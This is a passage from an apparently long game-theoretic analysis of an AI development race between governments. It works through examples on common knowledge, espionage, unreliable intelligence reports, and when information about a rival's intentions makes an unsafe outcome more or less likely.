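These results assume that players choose between a few distinct actions, such as the baseline and acceleration, but real governments can also go a little faster or slower. Morris and Shin show that approximate common knowledge can fail completely when players choose from a continuous range and want above all to match each other. Suppose each government picks a pace and wants to match its rival's, although both would be better off if they both went slowly when the danger was high and quickly when it was low. The two levels of danger are equally likely. The United States knows the level, while China relies on a report that is right 90% of the time.

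When the danger is high, the United States allows for a 10% chance that China has the wrong report and is going fast, so it goes slightly faster than a well-informed China would. When the danger is low, it goes slightly slower. The gap between the two American paces is therefore only 80% of the gap between China's. But China makes the same allowance, so the gap between its paces is only 80% of the American gap. Both can be true only if both gaps are zero, so each government keeps to a single pace, whatever the danger. The same holds for any report that is sometimes wrong. Governments in a real race want more than to match each other, so the result may not fully apply to them. It still suggests that an agreement to adjust the pace finely to the danger needs much better shared information than an agreement simply to hold back.

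### What complete information leaves open

Two players who know for certain that they are both cautious may still race, because holding back and accelerating are both equilibria for them. In the 40% case, the unsafe-win probability is 0.84 if such players hold back and 1 if they accelerate.

One way to judge which equilibrium is more likely is to ask what a player would do if it thought its rival equally likely to hold back or accelerate. Game theorists call the equilibrium that contains this choice risk-dominant. It is mutual restraint when c is 5 and mutual acceleration when c is 3, with a tie when c is 4. Two players with c at 3 would both much prefer mutual restraint, with a payoff of 0, to mutual acceleration, with a payoff of −3. But a player would lose only 0.1 by accelerating when its rival holds back, and 1.1 by holding back when its rival accelerates, so a player unsure of its rival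 would accelerate. According to *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015), models in which players have slightly different private information predict only the risk-dominant equilibrium, whereas common knowledge allows others. Complete information therefore makes restraint possible but fragile when both players have c at 3.

Knowing a rival's type is also different from seeing what it does. Two racing players that know each other's types are still in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would be tempted to secretly break a deal to hold back. The deal would need inspections that could detect cheating and a penalty large enough to deter it. Such a deal would also benefit both members of a mixed pair. Monitoring actions could therefore help in the 84% of races where knowing the types changes nothing.

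Finally, a government can change its mind without telling anyone, so a game that was complete on the day of a disclosure gradually becomes incomplete again. Two governments that have both remained cautious could then start to race unless they renew their disclosures.

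## Can knowing more leave a player worse off?

In the 40% case, cautious players gained when both players' types became common knowledge, and racing players lost nothing. But in other cases, a player can end up worse off after learning something true and relevant, even for free, because other players change their behaviour once they know the player has learned it.

### A single decision-maker

Knowing more cannot leave a player worse off if they face no opponent. In *A Tactical Reconnaissance Model*, Shapley (1949) considered whether a commander should order reconnaissance before a single bombing raid on a target of uncertain value. Good reconnaissance keeps the commander from wasting a large force on a worthless target or sending too small a force against a valuable one. Shapley wrote the paper for RAND, where the statistician David Blackwell wrote "Comparison of Reconnaissances" the same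 year.

A free report cannot lower the commander's expected payoff, because he can ignore it and do whatever he would have done without it. The worked example gives the same result if the rival's behaviour is fixed. Suppose a cautious player with c at 4 thinks its rival is equally likely to hold back or accelerate. It expects −2.4 from either choice. If it could learn the rival's choice first, it would make the same choice and expect −2. Each mistake lowers its payoff by 0.8, so with a report that is right 80% of the time it would expect −2.16.

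Some reports are worth nothing because they don't change what the player does. If the player is 80% sure that its rival will hold back, and a report that is right 75% of the time indicates that the rival will accelerate, the player should still think restraint 57% likely, so it would still hold back.

Blackwell went on to prove that source X is at least as useful as source Y to every decision-maker acting alone, whatever the payoffs, exactly when Y is a garbling of X (restated in Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020, *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*). Y is a garbling of X if someone who had only X's reports could imitate Y's by adding random errors. For example, a report that is right 80% of the time is a garbling of a perfect one, because anyone with perfect reports could imitate it by reversing one in five at random.

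The theorem does not rank many pairs of sources. Suppose one agency detects every acceleration but also raises false alarms, while another never raises a false alarm but misses half of all accelerations. Neither agency's reports are a garbled version of the other's, so which agency is better depends on whether false alarms or missed accelerations do more harm.

### A card game for two

Blackwell's argument treats the rest of the world as fixed, but *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* points out that competitors may change when a player investigates something other than them. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) adds that a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the value of a report may depend on which equilibrium the players reach.

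Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example they credit to Bassan and others. Ann and Ben guess the colour of a card, which is equally likely to be red or black. Ann guesses aloud, and then Ben guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, even if they are wrong. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

When neither knows the colour, Ben's best move is to contradict Ann, which gives each of them an even chance of winning $6, or $3 on average. When both know the colour, both name it and get $2 each. They also get $2 each if only Ann knows the colour and Ben knows that she does, because he can safely copy her.

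| What Ann knows | What Ben believes | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ann knows nothing | $3 | $3 |
| The colour | Ann knows the colour | $2 | $2 |
| The colour | Ann knows nothing | $6 | $0 |

Ann would pay up to $1 to avoid learning the colour in front of Ben. She can't protect herself by ignoring what she has learned and guessing at random, because Ben would still copy her and she would still get $2. A lone decision-maker can ignore a report and be as well off as before, but Ann would also have to convince Ben that she had never seen the card.

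An outsider who knows the colour can change what Ann and Ben win just by choosing what to tell them. *On the Value of Information in a Strategic Conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) calls such an outsider a maven and studies which outcomes the maven can bring about this way. In the card game, a maven could cost Ann and Ben a dollar each by announcing the colour, or get Ann the whole $6 by telling her secretly.

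### Secret information

In the last row of the table, Ann gains by knowing more because Ben is unaware that she does. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that this is the right comparison. He puts the case where a player is informed and the case where it is not into one larger game, and proves that a player who alone receives better information cannot be worse off for it in equilibrium. The others cannot tell whether the player has the information, so they cannot react to it, and Blackwell's argument applies again. The usual examples of harmful information compare two different games, one in which everybody knows that the player is informed and one in which everybody knows that it is not.

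Suppose Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that Ann has peeked at the card. He then expects her guess to be right 60% of the time, so contradicting her is worth $2.40 to him, more than the $2 he would get by copying. He contradicts her, and Ann gets $6 if she peeked and $3 on average if she didn't. If Ben instead puts the chance at 50%, he expects her to be right 75% of the time. Contradicting her is then worth only $1.50, so he copies her, and Ann gets $2 whether or not she peeked.

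Peeking never makes Ann worse off for a given level of suspicion from Ben, but she loses when his suspicion rises above one third, even if she hasn't peeked. Similarly, if a rival wrongly believes a government has excellent spies, that government could suffer all the disadvantages of being informed without getting any of the information.

Neyman's result also applies to the accuracy of a player's spying. Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano (2014), in *Entry and Espionage with Noisy Signals*, model a monopolist that may expand its capacity to keep a competitor out, and a competitor that spies on it before deciding whether to enter the market. If both firms know how accurate the spying is, the monopolist benefits more as accuracy increases, and the competitor is worse off if its spying is too accurate. If only the competitor knows, it gains from more accurate spying.

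A player that acts on secret information risks revealing that it has it. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) starts from the example of the Allies, who could read German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine. If they had stopped every attack they learned of, the Germans would have realised that their cipher was broken. In Wang's model, an informed player can succeed in every round, but its target ends the game for good once the player seems to be succeeding too often. Suppose the target's limit is one round in four. When one more success would cross that limit, the player can either take it and end the game, or fail on purpose for three rounds and then succeed again. Failing on purpose in this way indefinitely is best only if the player values the next round at more than about 82% of the present one.

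The target in Wang's model follows a fixed rule and never considers whether the failures are deliberate, while the target in Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) reasons more carefully. Each time the suspected spy fails to act on a secret, the target becomes less suspicious and more likely to communicate truthfully. This makes the next secret more valuable, so the spy is more tempted to act boldly and expose itself. If one decision settles an AI race, a government may have no reason to protect its access to secrets for later rounds, and could use everything it knew at once.

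### Public information that harms everyone

The loss in the card game comes from one player exploiting what another's guess reveals. Public information can do a different kind of harm by ruling out a bargain. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this harm in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), which analysed markets where people trade to protect themselves against risk.

Suppose a flood will destroy one of two farmers' harvests, and each is equally likely to lose. If they agree beforehand to share the surviving harvest, each is certain to get half. Now suppose that before they can make the deal, a forecaster announces which farm will flood, but too late to save any crops. The lucky farmer no longer has a reason to share. Each farmer still gets half a harvest on average, but now has an even chance of a full harvest or none. If both farmers dislike risk, both would have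 preferred no forecast, even though it was free and accurate and they both heard it. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

A forecast that came early enough to save some of the crops might still be worth having. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects. Public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to insure one another. Where insurance is the better protection, even free and precise public information leaves society worse off. Similarly, two governments unsure who would win an AI race might agree to share the benefits, but a public report identifying the winner would remove the winner's reason to sign.

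### When information always helps

Information cannot hurt its holder in a zero-sum game, because the holder can still use its old strategy, which guarantees the old payoff whatever the rival does. Any gain comes at the rival's expense, so the rival may well be worse off. Players with identical interests can share any information and do at least as well as before. The card game mixes conflict and common interest, because Ann and Ben compete for the $6 but also lose $2 between them whenever they agree. AI races do too, since each side wants to win and both want to avoid a disaster.

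Information published to both sides may help neither in a zero-sum game. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give the example of two players who each search one of two places for treasure and split it if they both choose correctly. If only one player knows where it is, that player's average share rises from one half to three quarters. If both know, each player's average share is one half again.

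Selective publication can still favour one side. In another of their examples, four situations are equally likely. Only the defender's choice matters in two of them, and only the attacker's matters in the other two. Full publication leaves each side with an average of one half. If an AI publishes the situation only when the defender's choice matters, the defender's average rises to three quarters.

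Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2001; journal version 2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, prove that information helps everyone under a more general condition. The condition is that, once the players have the better information, one combination of payoffs is best for every player at once. That combination is then an equilibrium outcome, and no equilibrium with worse information can give any player more. The condition is also necessary in a limited sense. For any range of possible payoffs in which no combination is best for everyone, better information makes a player worse off in some game with that range.

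In the worked example, two players with c above about 2.9 meet the condition. Each gets 0 when both hold back, and neither can do better. Better information leaves that outcome available, but the players may still fail to reach it because mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium. If either player may be a racing type, the condition fails, because a racing type gets 1.3 by accelerating alone. In that case, learning a rival's intentions can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on its details.

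Outside these special cases, theory gives little guidance. Borm (1988) compared several kinds of information that one side in a conflict might receive about a chance event, and found that almost any ranking of them is possible for both the informed side and its opponent. Talking to a rival adds a further complication, because someone who investigates before hearing from a better-informed party can end up worse off unless the game meets certain conditions (*In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, 2020).

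### Spying on actions

Intelligence about what a rival is doing can have very different effects from intelligence about what type of rival it is.

In *Games with espionage*, Solan and Yariv (2004) study a player that can buy an imperfect report on how its opponent has decided to respond. According to Wang, the spy gains by knowing the opponent's decision, but an opponent that expects to be spied on can use that decision to influence the spy, as if it had moved first.

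A shop that faces a possible competitor illustrates both effects. The shop first decides whether to respond with a price war if the competitor opens or to put up with it. Suppose its payoff is 2 if the competitor stays away, 1 if it puts up with the competitor and −1 if there is a price war. If the competitor can't see the shop's policy, planning a price war won't deter it, so the shop puts up with the competitor and gets 1. If the competitor could see the policy, the shop would commit to a price war, keep the competitor away and get 2. Solan and Yariv find that espionage occurs in games of this kind if and only if the payoffs with a hidden and a visible policy differ.

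Now suppose the competitor buys a report that is right with probability a, and enters the market only if the report predicts no price war. A shop that plans a price war expects 2a − (1 − a), or 3a − 1. A shop that plans to tolerate the competitor expects a + 2(1 − a), or 2 − a. The two plans must have the same expected payoff, because if one were better, every shop would choose it and the competitor would have no reason to spy. The payoffs are equal when a is 75%. Some shops then plan a price war and others don't, as also happens in the 1998 version of *Games with Espionage*. Each shop expects 1.25, which is more than it would expect if nobody had spied on it.

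The price of the report does not appear in that calculation. This fits Solan and Yariv's finding that, in nearly all games with two players and two choices each, the price of information affects whether the spy buys any, but not how much. They also find that the spy, despite knowing that the report could be wrong, acts on it as if it were certain, since a report the spy would disregard would not be worth paying for.

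Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, find another limit on how much intelligence a player should buy. In one of their games, A wins 1 from B if both choose the first option and 2 if both choose the second, and otherwise neither wins anything. A can pay an informant for a chance of learning B's choice, and the chance rises with the payment. However cheap the informant is, A never buys more than a 50% chance. If A bought more, B would always choose the first option, where it has less to lose, and A could predict that without an informant.

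In the worked example, seeing a rival's action can achieve more than knowing its type. Suppose each country has a 40% chance of being cautious, and the United States will see whether China has accelerated before making its own choice. China knows this. If a cautious China accelerates, either type of United States will accelerate too, so China gets −4. If it holds back, it gets 0 against a cautious United States and −4.8 against a racing one, or −2.88 on average. So a cautious China holds back, and a cautious United States sees this and does the same.

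China now needs to think the United States only 17% likely to be cautious, instead of 50%. The unsafe-win probability falls from 1 to about 0.77, which is lower than the 0.84 achievable when both types are common knowledge. By contrast, when the United States learned only China's type, both countries still accelerated. If the United States were more than 63% likely to be cautious, even a racing China would hold back, because accelerating would provoke a country that was probably willing to show restraint.

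This works only if the United States can reliably see China's choice and China cannot reverse it later. A cautious China also takes a risk by going first, because if the United States turns out to be racing, China gets −4.8 instead of the −4 it would have got by accelerating.

### Spying on types

*Spying in Contests* (Chen, 2017) models a winner-take-all contest between two players. Each player places either a high or a low value on the prize and knows only its own value. Whoever makes more effort wins, and the loser's effort is wasted. Before competing, each player can pay for a private report on the other's value, and more accurate reports cost more.

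Players try harder when they think they are evenly matched. Moderately accurate spying therefore saves both players effort, and both do better on average even after paying for it. Each benefits from its own report and from guessing what its rival has learned and how the rival will react.

Perfect spying brings no such gain. A player that places a low value on the prize knows that its rival has found this out, so it varies its effort to confuse the rival. The rival varies its own effort in response, and their payoffs are no higher than without spying. Chen's contest involves no shared disaster, so the gain from imperfect spying comes from reducing wasted effort, not from improving safety.

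The target of the spying may also know what the spy has learned. Palafox, Milzman and colleagues (2025) assume this as a worst case in *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games*. In their model, a defender must divide limited surveillance among three directions without knowing which one the attacker prefers. The attacker knows how the defender has divided its surveillance and what that surveillance has detected, and plans accordingly. The defender therefore has to consider both what its surveillance might reveal and how it will change the attack.

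### AI advisers

An AI that advises one side can cause the same problem as a spy. Mattsson and colleagues prove that an informed AI that tries to help a defender can lower the defender's payoff, even if its advice is private and correct. In their example, the world is in one of two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses between two actions, L and R. The table gives the defender's payoff first and then the attacker's.

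| Defender's choice | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Guess correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Decline to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guess wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker therefore plays R, and the defender gets 3. With the AI's help, the defender can always guess correctly, which raises its payoff by 1 whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and plays L, so the defender gets 2. If the attacker did not know about the AI, it would still play R, and the defender would get 4. As in the card game, the information helps its holder if the rival doesn't know the holder has it, and hurts otherwise.

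The defender would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. Without that commitment, the attacker has no reason to expect silence, because once the AI knows the state, it can always help the defender by revealing it.

Mattsson and colleagues also consider an AI that can only make public statements that everyone can verify. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which does best with a minor attack, which leaves the defender with 2. An AI that knows the defender's strength and wants to help will speak up when the defender is strong, because the attacker will then not attack and the defender will get 3. But the attacker will then take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI could prevent this by promising to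 stay silent, but it would have to promise before learning whether the defender was strong.

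## When does intelligence about intentions make a race more dangerous?

In the worked example, publishing both players' types makes the race safer when 40% of players are cautious but more dangerous when 60% are. At 60%, cautious players are willing to hold back without knowing their rival's type, and some of them stop once they learn it.

The figures below assume that players reach the most restrained equilibrium available to them, whether or not they have information. This assumption affects the figures, and a later part of this section drops it.

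### When 60% of players are cautious

Without information about each other's types, racing players accelerate and cautious players hold back, because the 60% chance that their rival will hold back is above their threshold of 50%. If types become common knowledge, two cautious players still hold back, but a cautious player facing a racing rival accelerates.

| Pair of types | How often it occurs | Unsafe wins without information | Unsafe wins with types common knowledge |
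|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| One cautious, one racing | 48% | 70% | 100% |
| Both racing | 16% | 100% | 100% |

The probability of an unsafe win is therefore 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.16 = 0.496 without information and 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64 with it. The whole increase comes from mixed pairs, where the cautious player accelerates too, removing the 30% chance of a safe win.

The cautious player still gains. When it meets a racing rival, which happens 40% of the time, it gets −4 by accelerating instead of −4.8 by holding back, so its expected payoff rises from −1.92 to −1.6. A racing player loses because it can no longer get 1.3 by outrunning a restrained rival. It now gets −1 against everyone, so its expected payoff falls from 0.38 to −1. Averaged over both types, the expected payoff falls from −1.00 to −1.36.

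The gain of 0.8 is the difference between what the cautious player gains and loses by accelerating. Its chance of winning rises from 30% to 50%, which is worth 2, but it gives up the 30% chance of a safe win, which was worth 1.2 (0.3 × 4). The rival loses the same 2, plus 0.3 for the extra danger. People outside the race bear the extra danger and get nothing in return. So even a government that fears disaster has good reason to want this information, and outsiders have good reason to prefer that the government not have it.

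In other games, informed players can harm each other so much that nobody gains. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) gives an example in which two players each choose how far to go in one direction or the other. Each wants to match its own type and, to some extent, its rival, but suffers when the rival goes far in either direction. If each learns which direction the other's type favours, both adjust their choices. By the example's formulas, choosing with better information raises a player's payoff by 0.07 to 0.24, depending on its type, but the wider spread of its rival's choices lowers it by 0.31, so every type ends up worse off than if nobody had communicated.

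### Spying by one side

If the United States secretly learns China's type and China learns nothing, the only races that change are those between a cautious United States and a racing China, which make up 24% of the total. The chance of an unsafe win in those races rises from 70% to 100%, so the overall probability of an unsafe win rises by 0.072, to 0.568. If China also spies, it rises by another 0.072, to 0.64.

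Keeping the spying secret makes no difference here. Even if China knew about it, a racing China would accelerate, and a cautious one would hold back because it would still expect a 60% chance of American restraint.

Spying is a prisoner's dilemma in this example. A country that could turn out to be either type gains 0.19 on average by spying (0.6 × 0.32) and loses 0.55 on average if its rival spies (0.4 × 1.38). Each country does better by spying, whatever the other does, but if both spy, each is 0.36 worse off than if neither did. Two countries unsure what kind of government they would have by the end of the race could both benefit from an enforceable ban on such spying. A government that already knew it was cautious would refuse the ban, because it gains from its own spying and loses nothing from its rival's.

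### Unreliable reports

Perfect knowledge of a rival's intentions is unrealistic, so here each player instead receives a private report on its rival's type that is right with probability r. Both players know r, and an error in one report does not make an error in the other more likely. A favourable report indicates a cautious rival, and an alarming report indicates a racing one.

1. Suppose every cautious player ignored its report. After an alarming report, the chance that the rival is cautious is 0.6(1 − r)/(0.6(1 − r) + 0.4r). This is at least 50% as long as r is no more than 0.6. Up to that accuracy, cautious players hold back whatever they read, and the unsafe-win probability stays at 0.496.
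2. If r is above 0.6, a cautious player with an alarming report accelerates, even if it thinks every cautious rival would hold back.
3. A cautious player with a favourable report now has a new worry. Its rival may be cautious but have received a false alarm about it. The rival holds back only if it is cautious and its own report is right, which has a probability of 0.6r²/(0.4 + 0.2r). That expression reaches 50% when r is 2/3.
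4. If r is between 0.6 and 2/3, cautious players therefore accelerate after favourable reports too, and the unsafe-win probability is 1.
5. If r is above 2/3, cautious players can follow their reports, holding back after favourable ones and accelerating after alarming ones.

| Accuracy of reports | Unsafe-win probability | Cautious type's payoff | Racing type's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports, or up to 60% | 0.496 | −1.92 | 0.38 |
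| 65% | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| 70% | 0.735 | −2.62 | −0.59 |
| 80% | 0.706 | −2.30 | −0.72 |
| 90% | 0.675 | −1.96 | −0.86 |
| 100% | 0.64 | −1.6 | −1 |

At 70% accuracy, for example, two cautious players both get favourable reports and hold back with probability 0.49. With probability 0.42 only one holds back, and the other has a 70% chance of winning. With probability 0.09 both accelerate. Cautious pairs therefore contribute 0.36 × (0.42 × 0.7 + 0.09), or about 0.138. In a mixed pair, the cautious player accelerates unless its report is wrong, which contributes 0.48 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.437. Racing pairs add 0.16, for a total of 0.735.

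Reports about rivals' intentions do not make the race safer at any level of accuracy. Cautious players gain from perfectly accurate reports, but reports less than about 91% accurate leave them worse off.

At 65% accuracy, all the players would be better off if they could agree to ignore their reports, but the agreement would not hold. Under it, a cautious player with an alarming report would see a 45% chance that its rival holds back. It would expect −2.57 from accelerating and −2.66 from holding back, so it would accelerate for an advantage of only 0.09. A player with a favourable report is 74% sure that its rival is cautious, but only 48% sure that its rival will hold back, because a cautious rival may have an alarming report and accelerate. The player therefore accelerates too, and cautious players end up with −4 instead of the −1.92 they would get if they all ignored their reports.

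Cancelling the subscription would work where ignoring the reports does not, provided that each side could see that the other had cancelled too.

This collapse closely resembles one in arms-race theory. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two states that each prefer not to arm unless the other does. If each thinks there is even a tiny chance that the other is a type that always arms, each state's fear can increase the other's until an arms race is certain. In the worked example, a 40% chance of a racing type is not enough to start this process, but it starts when reports make some cautious players more afraid than others.

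Middling information can also be the most dangerous in other models. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, describe a similar effect as "so-so signals are worst". In their model, one player moves first and the other sees an imperfect signal of that move. For some payoffs, the second player is most likely to respond aggressively when the signal is of intermediate quality, because a poor signal gives it little reason to respond and a good one seldom raises a false alarm.

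*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. Two AI firms each want to stop if the other does, but each fears that its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The firms can stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and trust the other to follow. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, but it also undermines the joint stop, because it tempts a firm to wait past the date for confirmation that its rival has stopped.

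In one of their numerical examples, a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. When news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive, stopping together is an equilibrium. When it takes less than about 0.56, a rational firm is willing to stop first. Between those two delays, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. The news in this model is about a rival's actions, while the fear is about whether the rival is rational, so partial information can be dangerous even when it isn't about intentions.

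### When trust is holding the race back

In the 40% case, cautious players accelerate when they have no information, so unreliable reports can't make them less restrained. Reports have no effect until they are 75% accurate. At that point, a cautious player with a favourable report can be 50% sure that its rival will hold back, and the probability of an unsafe win drops from 1 to 0.856. More accurate reports lower it further, towards 0.84.

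The next table compares no information with common knowledge of types for different shares of cautious players.

| Share of cautious players | Without information | With types common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.496 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.264 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.069 | 0.098 |

Intelligence about intentions can make a race more dangerous when trust had kept players from racing, but it helps when they already race out of distrust. When the share of cautious players, q, is below one half, information lowers the probability of an unsafe win by q², because pairs of cautious players stop racing each other. When q is one half or more, information raises that probability by 0.6q(1 − q), because 2q(1 − q) of pairs have only one cautious player, and each of these pairs loses its 30% chance of a safe win.

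The harm is greatest when the share of cautious players is just above the threshold. When nearly everyone is cautious, there are few racing rivals to discover, and reports must be more accurate to change anyone's behavior. A cautious player ignores an alarming report if its accuracy is no higher than the share of cautious players, so if 90% of players are cautious, an 85% accurate alarm changes nothing. A total collapse can happen only when the share is between 50% and about 65%.

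Applying this rule requires knowing how much cautious players fear a disaster, as well as how many of them there are, because the threshold depends on that fear. If their c is 3 instead of 4, they must be 92% sure that a rival will hold back, so everyone is already racing even when 60% of players are cautious, and publishing types can only help. If their c is 5, they need to be only 25% sure, so they hold back even when just 40% of players are cautious. Publishing types then raises the unsafe-win probability from 0.696 to 0.84. If their c is 7, a cautious player holds back even against a rival it knows is racing, so the information doesn't change its choice.

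*Why Good Experience Can End Joint Activity* (2026) has a related result about two parties deciding whether to take part in a joint activity. Public information changes the best payoffs they can reach only through the signals that stop them from taking part. The same is true of a race in which trust keeps the players cautious, because good news doesn't change what they do and any change comes from bad news.

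The direction of the effect can also depend on whether one competitor's effort helps or hinders the other's. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, model two players competing for a prize. Under strong patents, extra effort by the player investing more makes the other's effort less effective, but if knowledge leaks easily, it makes the other's effort more effective. Private uncertainty about costs reduces effort in the first case and increases it in the second. Uncertainty may therefore affect a race differently when developers quickly copy each other's methods than when they keep them secret, although the model doesn't include a disaster that would harm both players.

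Learning about one's own intentions can be safer than learning about a rival's. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models two parties that escalate until one concedes or a disaster leaves both with nothing. Neither is sure how much winning is worth to it. If the parties are otherwise identical and each privately gets a better estimate of that value, a peaceful end becomes more likely and both do better on average. A party that learns winning is worth less than it thought concedes sooner, while one that learns it is worth more holds out longer. The earlier concessions matter more because the confrontation ends as soon as either party concedes.

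This result has limits. If the two parties differ from the start, improving only one party's self-knowledge can make disaster more likely. Another limit is that the game ends peacefully when one side gives way, whereas an AI developer that gives way may leave a reckless rival to carry on. Still, a government that has never worked out how much it fears losing control of AI might do better to study that question before it studies its rivals.

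### Other equilibria and other payoffs

In the 60% case, restraint depends on what players expect of each other, because universal acceleration is also an equilibrium. If all players would accelerate without information, the probability of an unsafe win is 1, and publishing their types could lower it to 0.64. If cautious players who know each other's types always coordinate on restraint, publishing types lowers the average danger when the chance of reaching the restrained equilibrium without information is below about 71%. An analyst who sees that most governments are cautious therefore also needs to know whether they expect restraint from each other.

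Publication could instead unsettle expectations so much that even cautious pairs began to race, which would raise the probability from 0.496 to 1.

The harm from perfect information also depends on how danger arises. In the original RAND game, both countries bear the disaster cost as soon as either accelerates. With c still at 4 and 1, the cautious type's threshold is still 50%, but its restraint no longer reduces the danger when its rival races. The chance that someone accelerates is 0.64 with or without perfect information. The average payoff is also −1.36 either way, because perfect information only redistributes the prize from the racing type to the cautious type.

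Unreliable information remains harmful under RAND's rule. The thresholds stay at 0.6 and 2/3, so 65% accurate reports raise the chance of danger from 0.64 to 1, and 70% accurate reports raise it to 0.82. The added danger comes from false alarms between cautious players, who would otherwise have faced none. Abraham and colleagues also mention that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. Perfect information would then be somewhat harmful again, because a cautious player that discovered a racing rival would again add to the risk.

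The rule also assumes that racing types exist. If every government saw the race as Katzke and Futerman do, and would race only if it expected others to, there would be none to discover, and accurate information about intentions could only reassure. False alarms would still do damage, and a government that wrongly believed it had a dominant reason to race would behave as a racing type until someone changed its mind.

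### Reports that both sides share

When reports are 65% accurate, two cautious players with favourable reports race because neither knows what the other has read. Relying on the same source would reduce this doubt, because their reports would then be either both right or both wrong. Publishing both reports would also reduce it, because each player would see what its rival has read about it. The table gives the unsafe-win probability in the 60% case.

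| Accuracy | Private reports, independent errors | Private reports, shared errors | Both reports published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1 | 0.716 | 0.815 |
| 70% | 0.735 | 0.705 | 0.793 |
| 90% | 0.675 | 0.662 | 0.695 |

Either change prevents the total collapse. If errors are shared, a player whose favourable report is right knows that its rival's is right too. If reports are published, two cautious players hold back when both are favourable, because each can see that the other has no cause for alarm.

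Once reports are 70% accurate, publishing them does slightly worse than keeping them private. If a published report wrongly identifies China as racing, a cautious United States accelerates, and China sees why and accelerates too. Had the report been private, China might have held back and kept a 30% chance of winning safely, though holding back would have hurt China considerably. The probability of an unsafe win stays above 0.496 in every version, so bad intelligence is still not useful when shared, although sharing makes it less harmful.

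Publishing intelligence has a bigger advantage over keeping it private when players meet repeatedly. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, players take turns moving first and care only about the current round. Racing types always accelerate, and a player sometimes misreads a cautious rival's restraint as acceleration. If misreadings are public, a cautious player that sees its rival start to accelerate knows that a misreading is the reason, and keeps holding back until the rival reads it correctly. Two cautious players therefore end up cooperating. If misreadings are private, a single one can start a permanent race.

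With the worked example's payoffs, one misreading can lead both countries to race if each starts out believing there is a 40% chance that its rival is racing, and misreads restraint 5% of the time. China misreads American restraint in the first round, becomes 93% sure that the United States is racing, and accelerates when its turn comes. The United States doesn't know about the misreading, and becomes 87% sure that China is racing. A player will no longer hold back first once it is more than 82% sure, so the United States accelerates too. From then on, neither sees anything to change its mind.

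If misreadings happened 10% of the time, the United States would reach only 78% after the same events, and would try holding back again. An error does more damage when both sides think errors are rare. An intelligence service that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy would have fewer false alarms, but the remaining ones might do permanent damage.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) uses a similar model but adds a way to offset such errors. A player that has privately seen something alarming can, at some loss to itself, send its rival a private reassurance before either acts. This makes conflict less likely to start between two well-meaning players and does not prolong conflicts that start anyway.

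### Worst-case readings

Intelligence can also be biased in one direction. For example, an agency might never miss a racing rival but report a cautious one as racing with probability f. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model misreadings as one-sided in the same way, mainly for simplicity. If both countries in the 60% case have such an agency and know its bias, the result depends on f.

- If f is at most 50%, cautious players follow their reports. The unsafe-win probability is 0.735 when f is 20%, and 0.856 when it is 50%.
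- If f is between 50% and 2/3, everyone accelerates. A favourable report proves that the rival is cautious, but the rival has probably received a false alarm.
- If f is 2/3 or more, alarms are so common that cautious players ignore them, and the probability returns to 0.496.

An agency with the opposite bias would never raise a false alarm but would sometimes report a racing rival as cautious. If it made that mistake 20% of the time, the unsafe-win probability would be 0.611, well below the 0.735 for the same rate of false alarms. Two cautious players would always hold back, and a few cautious players would mistakenly hold back against racing rivals.

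In this example, a false alarm and a missed racing rival each lower a cautious country's payoff by 0.8, so the country has no selfish reason to prefer false alarms. But a false alarm about a restrained rival lowers that rival's payoff by 4.8 and creates danger where there was none. Missing a racing rival raises that rival's payoff by 2.3 and leaves a 30% chance that the race ends safely. An agency that errs on the side of alarm to be careful therefore makes the race more dangerous.

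Biased intelligence can do great harm if governments underestimate the bias, even when it would do no harm if they knew its size. Suppose both agencies wrongly report 70% of cautious rivals as racing, while both governments believe the figure is 20%. After a report of racing, a cautious government thinks its rival is only 23% likely to be cautious, so it accelerates, and the unsafe-win probability is 0.922. If the governments knew the true figure, they would realise that a rival was still 51% likely to be cautious after such a report, and both could hold back. Learning their own agencies' false-alarm rate would reduce the unsafe-win probability to 0.496, which is lower than it would be with perfect intelligence about each other.

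## Is intelligence about capabilities different?

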